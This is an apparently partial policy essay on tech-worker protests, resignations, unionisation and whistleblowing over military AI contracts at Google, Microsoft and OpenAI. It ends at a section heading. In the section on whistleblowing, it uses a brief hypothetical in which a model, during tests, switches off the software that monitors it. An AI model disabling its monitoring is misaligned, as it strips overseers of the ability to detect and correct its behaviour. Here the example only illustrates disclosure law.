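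The protest may have slowed Maven down. Kraus calls it a major setback, although the project still spread to more than 60 sites during 2018. A delay would not necessarily have been good. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not held back AI for drone cameras. Nobody can test this claim, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Still, protesters who want credit for delaying a targeting system have to consider that it might sometimes have prevented a mistake, and also that faster targeting lets commanders order more strikes, which could easily kill more civilians than better detection saves.

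### HoloLens and Nimbus

Microsoft employees wrote a similar letter in February 2019. The company had a US Army contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and the Army had written that it wanted the device to increase "lethality". About 50 employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and appoint an independent ethics board. They published the letter on a Friday. By Monday Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms.

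Google had given in only eight months earlier, and engineers were no easier to replace in 2019, so scarce talent alone cannot have decided the outcome. Microsoft's leaders had also prepared their position in October 2018, when they publicly committed the company to supplying the US military and said that employees who objected could ask to work on something else. This offer probably reduced the pressure, because the employees who cared most could avoid the project without leaving the company or changing its policy. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril in 2025, but this had little to do with the protest and came after years of trouble with the headset, which had given some soldiers headaches and nausea.

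Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. Employees wrote open letters against it for years without result. In April 2024 some of them occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the cloud chief's office, and police arrested nine. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Google then fired more than two dozen people. The organisers put the eventual total at about 50. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

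Google said it had punished disruption, not opinions, and that everyone it fired had been directly involved. Some of those dismissed denied this and complained to the US labour board. Either way, the dismissals made protest look riskier to other employees. Occupying an office shows much more commitment than signing a letter, but many outsiders will accept it as a reason to fire people.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

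The case that looks most like a second Maven is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. Employees had campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military since 2024 under the name No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). They circulated a petition, interrupted executives' speeches and held vigils, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

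On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. That month protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

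The press investigation was almost certainly the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision to withdraw services. The protesters' campaign had run for more than a year without stopping any service, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. Smith also credited the Guardian's reporting, which contained information Microsoft could not have obtained itself because it does not look at its customers' data. The services Microsoft withdrew matched the reported abuse. The protesters had wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but most of that work continued.

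Employees still contributed, though perhaps more as sources than as protesters. The journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company. The campaign may also have made the story harder for executives to ignore, but we can't tell how much, because there is no comparable case where the article appeared without a protest.

Microsoft also had a rule against mass surveillance of civilians and could enforce it. Google might not have been able to do the same in Israel. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending services because of how Israel uses them. Unit 8200 seems to have lost little, because it had reportedly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon instead.

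### Google's letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The employees wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

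The signatories wanted Google to reject all classified work, even though it includes plenty of harmless translation and analysis. They argued that Google cannot monitor what happens on an isolated classified network, so it could not separate harmless uses from harmful ones. *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, from The Next Web, summarises their complaint as "trust us" being the only guardrail.

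Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The two sides must have settled most of the terms before the letter appeared. Managers had known since February that many researchers objected, because some had petitioned Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, and others had signed a joint letter with OpenAI staff. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon. If so, these reassurances probably delayed the protesters. Employees learned of the signing from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats.

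### The terms of the contract

Google has not published the contract. Most of what the public knows comes from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Reuters said in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report, but *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who confirmed that the deal covers "all lawful use". Four reported provisions matter most.

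- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both parties agree that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not what the system is meant for, and that it "should not be used for" either unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. The text counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.
- Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
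- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Lawyers object first to the word "should". In a contract, "shall" or "will" normally creates a duty, and if one party breaches it, the other may be able to end the contract or claim damages. "Should" expresses a wish, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that the clause creates "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". If an officer used Gemini to run an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have done something both parties had called undesirable, but it would not be in breach.

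Replacing "should not" with "shall not" would help, but the clause would still be weak. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points out in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person makes a decision after a target is identified and before the order to fire. The clause can also be read as allowing domestic mass surveillance with such oversight. Google would still have to detect violations on a network it cannot see.

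The promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it seems to, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that feeding such data to an AI system could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. A contract that merely repeated the law in binding language would still help. *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's deal, explains that such a term gives the company its own remedy. A company generally cannot sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights, but it can complain that a customer broke their agreement.

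The provision on safety filters may be the most important one. A model trained to refuse a request will refuse it on a classified network too, so filters are the one limit that does not depend on Google monitoring how the model is used. Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety systems, but it has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warns that other clauses may undermine that assurance.

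For now, the technology limits the risk from autonomous weapons. A Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, and that the bigger worry is the precedent for more capable systems. Language models could be used sooner to select targets, because the Maven Smart System already uses them. Maven has relied on Anthropic's Claude, and CSIS could not say which company's model would come next.

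Google gave several reasons for signing. In Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said the company helps government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and infrastructure defence. The spokesperson called access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms a responsible way to support national security, and repeated that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

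Most of the spokesperson's examples are work that AI researchers tend to accept, and a contract limited to them would probably have caused much less trouble. Walker's argument is harder to dismiss, since a democracy does need good technology to defend itself. It supports working with the Pentagon, which Google could have done on stricter terms if the Pentagon had agreed, but it does not explain why Google accepted terms that appear weaker than OpenAI's.

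### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

Employees often blame layoffs for their weak position. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting has weakened staff and that companies hope AI may replace engineers. This may well have discouraged people from signing the Google petition, which had about 1,000 signatures by early May. AI Productivity's *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block* puts the company's workforce at more than 180,000, so under 0.6% had signed, about a ninth of the share that signed in 2018. But layoffs do not explain why Microsoft refused its employees' demands in 2019, when the job market was strong. They also matter less for leading AI researchers, because Google would struggle to replace them in any year.

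Tighter control of internal communication probably explains more of the drop in signatures. Laura Nolan says that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the letter, or even of the deal. Both are critics of the company, but their accounts fit the numbers. Still, Google signed the deal within hours of the letter's publication, without waiting to see how many more people would join, so even 4,000 names that Monday probably would not have stopped it.

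Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" terms. It could have made the same excuse in 2018, but the Maven petitioners rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, and Google left the project. The OpenAI and xAI deals may, however, explain the quality of Google's terms. OpenAI negotiated in February, when the Pentagon was about to lose Anthropic and urgently needed a replacement. By April the Pentagon had two other suppliers for classified work, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that he wanted to avoid depending on any single vendor, according to Tom's Hardware. Google was in a weaker position than OpenAI had been to insist on anything.

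Fear of retaliation is the clearest difference between the two years. When Google left Maven, it lost some revenue and goodwill. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which required defence contractors to remove its model from their Pentagon work. Google's managers had good reason to consider that risk. But they have not said publicly that it influenced them, and they had been moving towards defence work for years before the threat to Anthropic. OpenAI faced the same threat and apparently got better terms, so fear cannot fully explain Google's contract.

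The remaining explanation is management's own view of defence work, which changed first. Google bid for the Pentagon's new cloud contract in 2021, before the large technology layoffs and well before the dispute with Anthropic. It dropped its exclusion of weapons in February 2025 and won a Pentagon AI contract that July. Its leaders were divided and surprised in 2018, but by 2026 they were telling staff that the company "proudly" worked with the US military. Most likely, Google's leaders wanted the deal, and the treatment of Anthropic gave them another reason not to reconsider. Layoffs and quieter internal channels kept the opposition small enough to ignore.

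The money at stake explains little about Google's decisions. In 2018, Google gave up work it expected to bring in as much as $250 million a year. The 2025 contract it amended in 2026 was worth at most $200 million. Both sums are tiny for Google. It may have cared more about later contracts and its standing with the government, which the contract's price does not reflect.

Timing also helped the Maven protesters. They published their letter 11 months before the contract expired, so Google could satisfy them by not renewing it. The 2026 signatories had only hours before Google signed the new agreement, and afterwards they were asking it to back out of a deal with a government that had just punished a competitor. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that the organisers have promised to continue, with the slogan "Maven is not over". Their best opportunity may come when Google and the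 Pentagon next renegotiate, but they may not know when that is, because Google did not tell its staff about the last negotiation.

In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven after employees protested in 2018, and worried that it might do so again. A successful protest can therefore make a company a less attractive supplier for years. It also gives the company's managers a reason to prove that they no longer listen to protesters.

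## Resignation, unions and the bargaining power of technical staff

A petition worries managers mainly because the people who sign it might leave. In 2026, at least four people resigned from OpenAI or Google over military work, one of them after trying for months to win over Google's chief scientist. Staff at Google DeepMind in London also began the legal process of forming a union. Neither the resignations nor the union effort has yet ended a military contract, although these workers' skills are among the scarcest in the world.

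### Why some developers are hard to replace

Few people have trained a leading AI model, so a company that loses one has to recruit from a handful of competitors. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two anonymous employees and a former colleague. They said that departures worry DeepMind so much that it has not laid anyone off in years, and that the technology may change faster than the company can train new people. Steinhorn is sympathetic to the union, and her interviewees had reason to overstate their value, but the enormous pay packages that AI companies offer top researchers also suggest that these people are hard to replace.

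Technical staff differ widely in bargaining power. A company can divide one departing engineer's work among the rest of the team, but it is harder to replace the few senior people who understand how the whole model fits together, and others may follow them out. Alex Turner, the research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind, thought that ten such people could have more influence than a hundred ordinary engineers.

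AI staff had their clearest success in a dispute over a company's leadership, not over weapons. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees were in an unusually strong position. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, so they risked little by leaving, and many owned OpenAI shares that the crisis threatened to make worthless. Developers who object to a military contract have no such offer, and the contract may well make their shares more valuable.

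### Comparing a contract with the cost of departures

A made-up example shows how managers might weigh a threat to leave. Suppose a contract would bring in $50 million of profit. Signing it would raise each of 100 engineers' chance of leaving by 5 percentage points, and replacing one costs $2 million in recruitment and lost time. The expected loss is 100 × 0.05 × $2 million = $10 million, so the company signs.

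Suppose the company also has a lead researcher whose departure would delay its main model and cost it $500 million. If signing raises the chance that this person leaves by 20 percentage points, the expected loss rises by 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million. The total expected loss is then $110 million, more than twice the profit, so the company should refuse.

But refusing can also be expensive. If it carries a 10% risk that the government retaliates and costs the company $1 billion, avoiding that risk adds $100 million to the value of signing. That brings the total to $150 million, so the company signs after all. To change the decision again, signing would have to make the lead researcher at least 28% more likely to leave. By punishing Anthropic, the US government probably weakened the bargaining power of developers at every other AI company.

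A researcher's leverage depends on how much more likely they are to leave if managers refuse their demand. Someone who would leave anyway has no leverage, and neither does someone whom managers expect to stay regardless. Managers can only guess at these probabilities, so researchers gain by making a threat to resign believable, for example by naming a date or lining up another job.

### How retention offers can split a group

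Several senior people could agree to leave together, but Turner thought Google could easily break up such a group with retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. Suppose, for example, that a company would lose $60 million if three of its five senior researchers left over a $100 million contract, and $250 million if all five left, because nobody else understands the system. If the five stick together, the company should give up the contract.

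The company instead pays two of the five staff $15 million each to stay. Even if the other three leave, it loses only $90 million ($30 million in bonuses and $60 million from the departures) and keeps a contract worth $100 million. The three can see that leaving would no longer stop the contract, so they may stay too.

The company might not even have to pay, because each member has to guess how committed the others are. Someone who suspects that two colleagues are negotiating privately has reason to negotiate first. A union can reduce this problem by bargaining for everyone at once. Turner tried to avoid it altogether by relying on one person.

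### Turner's campaign inside Google

Most of the evidence about this campaign comes from Turner. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind head Demis Hassabis do not appear to have answered his account in public. Turner also keeps most of his conversation with Dean private, so Dean's reasons are missing.

In January 2026 officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot and killed two people. Turner's first target was Google's sale of cloud services to the agencies responsible. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner remembered that Dean, Google's 30th employee, who helped lead its Gemini project, had criticised the immigration authorities online. He decided that Dean might be the only ally he needed.

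Turner wrote to Dean in February. Dean agreed to meet him for lunch and suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business, none of whom replied. Before the lunch, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner began trying to stop Google from accepting "any lawful use" terms. He posted warnings in an internal discussion channel and privately asked people who reacted with a heart to sign a petition to Dean, meant to assure him of their support. About 250 people signed within a day or two. Several senior employees also signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with staff from rival companies.

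Turner expected Pichai to respond to any threat with vague promises, so he wanted Dean to have specific terms to demand. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, and experts in military and surveillance law commented on it. The proposal ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. It also called for a review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts.

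Under the proposal, these reviewers could delay a deal by at most ten days but could not veto it. Google's cloud business would hold two of the body's seven seats. Executives could overrule the body, but all AI staff would learn of it in an annual report. Executives would also have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches before dissolving it. Turner included some demands he expected to trade away, such as letting the reviewers appeal to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

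At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and the two senior staff stopped replying. Google signed its deal on 27 April. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

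Because the contract contains no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. This inference is weak, since Dean may have threatened and failed, or Pichai may have feared the government more than losing Dean. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed terms, so Dean could at most have got Google to walk away. The campaign therefore leaves open whether one indispensable person could have stopped the deal, though it shows how hard it can be to get that person to try.

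Dean did leave in August, though with no publicly stated link to the contract, and Turner reports that Pichai tried to keep him.

Hassabis has described a different way to influence a company. According to Turner, he told his biographer that he had once wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust, but later preferred to build trust and have a seat "at the table". Turner objects that this seat produced no binding limits in the Pentagon contract. Hassabis could fairly reply that outsiders rarely hear about deals executives prevent or improve. But outsiders cannot check such a claim, which is partly why Turner now wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

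### Who resigned in 2026

Four people publicly linked their resignations to military work.

| Person | Work | Resigned | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI | March | Too little deliberation over surveillance and lethal autonomy |
| Alex Turner | Research at Google DeepMind | June | A classified contract without binding limits |
| René Mayrhofer | Android security at Google | June | Google's military contracts |
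| Sofia Liguori | Research on electricity grids at Google DeepMind | October | Contracts with the US and Israeli militaries |

There were others whose names are not public. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to. Liguori was one of the BBC's sources, so the total could be anywhere from five or six to a few dozen.

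The four differed in what they objected to. Kalinowski wrote that AI has "an important role in national security" (Oreskovic, 2026), but objected to how quickly OpenAI had agreed to the deal. Mayrhofer describes himself as a pacifist, according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*, and *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) quotes him calling his decision "unavoidable". A better contract might have persuaded Kalinowski and perhaps Turner to stay, but probably not Mayrhofer.

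These resignations did not put much pressure on either company, because few of the four worked on the models that armed forces were buying. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) carried a statement in which OpenAI stressed that Kalinowski was not a researcher and did not run the whole robotics division. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the company had no plans to replace her. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the loss, but if it really didn't need a successor, her departure did it little harm.

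Liguori's work was even further from the battlefield. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to make electricity grids more efficient. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, quotes her as later calling this "building the nice face of the devil". The day after Google's Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her farewell letter urged colleagues to "stay human", according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

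Liguori's resignation did have one concrete result. She published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for the rest of her life, and she found no other leading AI company with such a strict clause. After the publicity, Steinhorn reports, DeepMind began looking at ways to amend these clauses, including for people who had already signed them. Amending them would not change any military contract, but it would make it easier for employees who resign later to explain why they left.

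### Why so few left

In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation took on autonomous weapons work. Google has far more than 1,000 AI staff, but only three people have publicly resigned from the company this year over military work.

Part of the gap arises because the survey asked about building lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Google sold a general-purpose model with weak limits on its use. Many people who would refuse to build a weapon can accept that. The survey also counted threats to leave, and some staff may have made these privately, got a transfer or a promise, and stayed. Others may have left without saying why, and DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparagement gave them good reason to keep quiet. The public count is therefore too low, though it is unlikely to be off by hundreds.

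Staff who resign may lose shares or visas, and some DeepMind staff in Britain reportedly cannot join a competitor for up to a year. These risks and restrictions explain much of the remaining reluctance to resign. Staff could also conclude from the results of earlier departures that their own would not change anything.

The April 2026 letter to Pichai has about 1,000 signatures, and there have been three named resignations. The ratio of resignations to signatures is roughly the same as after Project Maven in 2018, but the match is partly coincidence because both resignation counts are rough.

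Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori all left after Google had signed, when their departures could no longer affect the decision. Turner thinks he would have stayed only a few months longer if Google had not signed, so Google would have gained little by giving in to keep him. The campaign for a union also lost an active member when Liguori left.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Staff began organising after Google dropped its exclusion of weapons in February 2025. Unions are rare in the industry, and Steinhorn cites official US figures showing that only 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one. The DeepMind campaign asks for four main things, listed in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026):

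- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of Google's promise not to make AI for weapons or surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds.

In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them so that they could negotiate on behalf of staff. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reported that DeepMind's UK workers had voted 98% in favour of unionising. This figure is misleading, because Fortune (2026) found that no vote had taken place among employees in general. The voters were presumably already union members.

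Google declined but offered to negotiate through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The talks failed. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public tribunal that decides such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. The application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, though Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200.

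John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". A company spokesman said Google DeepMind had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

The committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the route to a ballot.

1. The union writes to the employer, who has 10 working days to respond.
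2. If the employer refuses but is willing to negotiate, they have another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend.
3. If that fails, the union can apply to the committee. A panel of three people checks several conditions, including that at least 10% of the workers concerned are union members.
4. The two sides try to agree on which jobs the union would represent. If they cannot, the panel decides.
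5. If more than half of these workers are members, the panel normally recognises the union without a vote. Otherwise an independent organisation runs a secret ballot, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.

The DeepMind unions have reached the third step. If Google disputes which jobs to include, the remaining steps could easily last until February 2027.

The process has become much easier for unions. Until April 2026, they had to show at the start that most workers were likely to support them, and then win the votes of at least 40% of everyone in the group. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that both requirements have gone. In a group of 1,000, a union used to need at least 400 votes. Now, if only 300 people vote, 151 votes are enough. Turnout still matters, because a union with only 151 votes would put little pressure on Google, and the organisers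 hope that more than half the office will vote.

Union supporters also have protections that petition signers lack. Once the panel accepts an application, Google may not dismiss or threaten workers to influence the result. If it did and then defied an order to remedy this, the panel could recognise the union without a ballot. But the unions also take a risk, because once an application is accepted, they cannot apply again for the same group for three years.

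### What the union could negotiate

UK law would not require Google to discuss its military contracts with a recognised union. Compulsory bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays, and the union also has a right to be consulted on training. Bargaining over anything else requires the employer's agreement. Management has reportedly told staff this, and it appears to be correct. Unite the Union itself asked workers to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

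The union could still raise its other demands in the same meetings. It might accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics board, although members who joined for the pay might object. It could also threaten to strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and companies "cannot afford strikes", but said she did not think one was close. UK law generally protects strikes only if they are mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. A strike for the right to refuse certain projects might qualify, but one to make Google cancel a contract with a foreign army would be much harder to defend in court.

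A right to refuse is probably the most achievable of the four demands, because Google could grant it without giving up any revenue. It is also weak for that reason, since the company can replace an engineer who steps aside, and the person most likely to object is then no longer on the project. Refusal has more effect when many members of a small team refuse together, as nine Google engineers did in 2018 when they would not build the air gap.

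General-purpose models make a right to refuse military work hard to define. If the right covered every contribution to a product that armed forces use, much of DeepMind could stop work, and Google would not agree to that. A right limited to custom military projects would miss most of what the Pentagon now buys from AI companies.

The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them. Recruitment may get easier because a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that another union, Prospect, will use this right at Google. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seem to worry more about human extinction than about military contracts.

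### Developers who want to do defence work

Many developers would gladly take the jobs that objectors leave. Even in 2020, more AI professionals in US industry felt positive than negative about Pentagon projects. In June 2025 senior technologists from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joined the US Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels to advise on technology. Such people may understand the risks but think that precise weapons kill fewer civilians, or that it would be worse for an authoritarian state to have the best AI.

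Specialist companies such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany recruit engineers who want to work on defence. Anyone who joins them already knows what the products are for, so an internal revolt over weapons is very unlikely.

Resignations can make a general AI company's staff more like a defence firm's. If 20 people on a team of 100 object to military work and ten of them leave, their replacements will have applied after reading about the company's military contracts, so perhaps only one of the ten will object. The team will still have 100 people, but only 11 objectors instead of 20, so fewer people will sign the next petition.

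Objectors still have some bargaining power. A supporter of defence work can replace an objector only if the supporter has the same skills, and only a few people in the world may be able to replace the most senior researchers. Developers who support the armed forces can also be effective critics of a particular contract, because officials can't easily dismiss them as pacifists.

### Developers in China

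A strategy that works only in democracies could restrain only one side of a military rivalry. Chinese developers also have scarce skills, but far fewer ways to use them to pressure their government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The only legal unions belong to a federation that the Communist Party controls. Leaving the country may also be difficult, since the AI company DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports in 2025.

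Chinese technology workers sometimes protest. In 2019 programmers used the code-sharing site GitHub to campaign against "996" schedules of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Two years later China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. But working hours are a much safer subject than the army, and Chinese developers seem never to have publicly petitioned against military AI.

Private discussion is probably a better route. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines that included AI systems helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The meeting resembled the Pugwash meetings of the Cold War, when Soviet scientists could not campaign in public but could talk to their leaders. Such talks might lead to limits that governments on both sides see as useful, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. They are much less likely to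 stop an ordinary contract between a Chinese company and the army.

American officials can use this difference against their own developers by arguing that if Chinese engineers cannot refuse, American refusals only help China. This argument is stronger against a general boycott than against specific limits. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for instance, would hardly weaken the United States in a war with China.

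### When AI does more of the work

AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, which should make ordinary software engineers easier to replace. It could also weaken a strike by handling routine maintenance while staff are out. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

For a while, automation may instead increase the bargaining power of the most senior people. If a company needs only a few experts to choose experiments and direct AI agents, each of them becomes more important, and a small group could act together more easily than a workforce of thousands. But these experts are the best paid and the closest to management, and a company that depends on ten people can afford to offer each of them a very large bonus.

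## Warnings about safety risks from inside AI companies

Developers who cannot persuade their employer can take their concerns to the public or to legislators. Such campaigns about safety risks contributed to a California law that, since January 2026, has protected some employees who report catastrophic dangers from AI. The law does not stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model.

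### Warnings, disclosures and leaks

Suppose an engineer discovers in tests that a new model switches off the software that monitors it. If she writes online that her company cannot control its models, that is a public warning. If she sends the test results to an official under a law that forbids her employer from punishing her for it, that is a protected disclosure, which is what lawyers usually mean by whistleblowing. If she gives the results to a journalist without permission, that is a leak. A public warning gives readers only her opinion, which the company can easily contradict. A leak gives them evidence, but she can be fired and sued for it.

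William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, also distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets would help a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is anything a company has not published, including internal discussions and safety findings with no commercial value. The engineer could reveal that the model disabled its monitor without explaining how the company trained it, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would forbid disclosing either.

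### Two letters in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, but the heads of the leading labs did not, and no lab paused.

Those heads did sign a much shorter text two months later. It was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The statement committed them to nothing, so it was easy to sign. But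 it was harder for politicians to dismiss extinction as a worry of outsiders once the people selling the technology had signed.

Governments responded in 2023, but none imposed a pause. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded an institute to test models. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

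The letters probably helped to put extinction on the agenda, though ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also met the British prime minister the week before the statement appeared, and that meeting may have mattered more than the statement's other 350 signatures.

### The right to warn

Staff below that level found it harder to speak out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law would have done little to help him.

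That June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat reported that 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI researchers and that the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Every signatory still employed by OpenAI was anonymous. They complained that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a crime or other breach of the law, whereas most of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

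1. Companies should not make staff promise not to criticise them over risks, or take away earned benefits from those who do.
2. Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

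The fourth principle went furthest, because it would have protected some leaks.

OpenAI had already begun to release former employees from their non-disparagement terms. It replied to the letter by pointing to its existing channels, such as an anonymous hotline, and did not adopt the four principles as a package. Whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Their allegations, as summarised by Tech Policy Press, included that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. The company says it has since corrected the agreements.

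One researcher's refusal, followed by bad publicity, led OpenAI to change its employment terms. This was a success, but OpenAI could make the change easily because it did not require delaying a product. But Google DeepMind still had a lifelong ban on disparagement when Sofia Liguori published her contract in 2026.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

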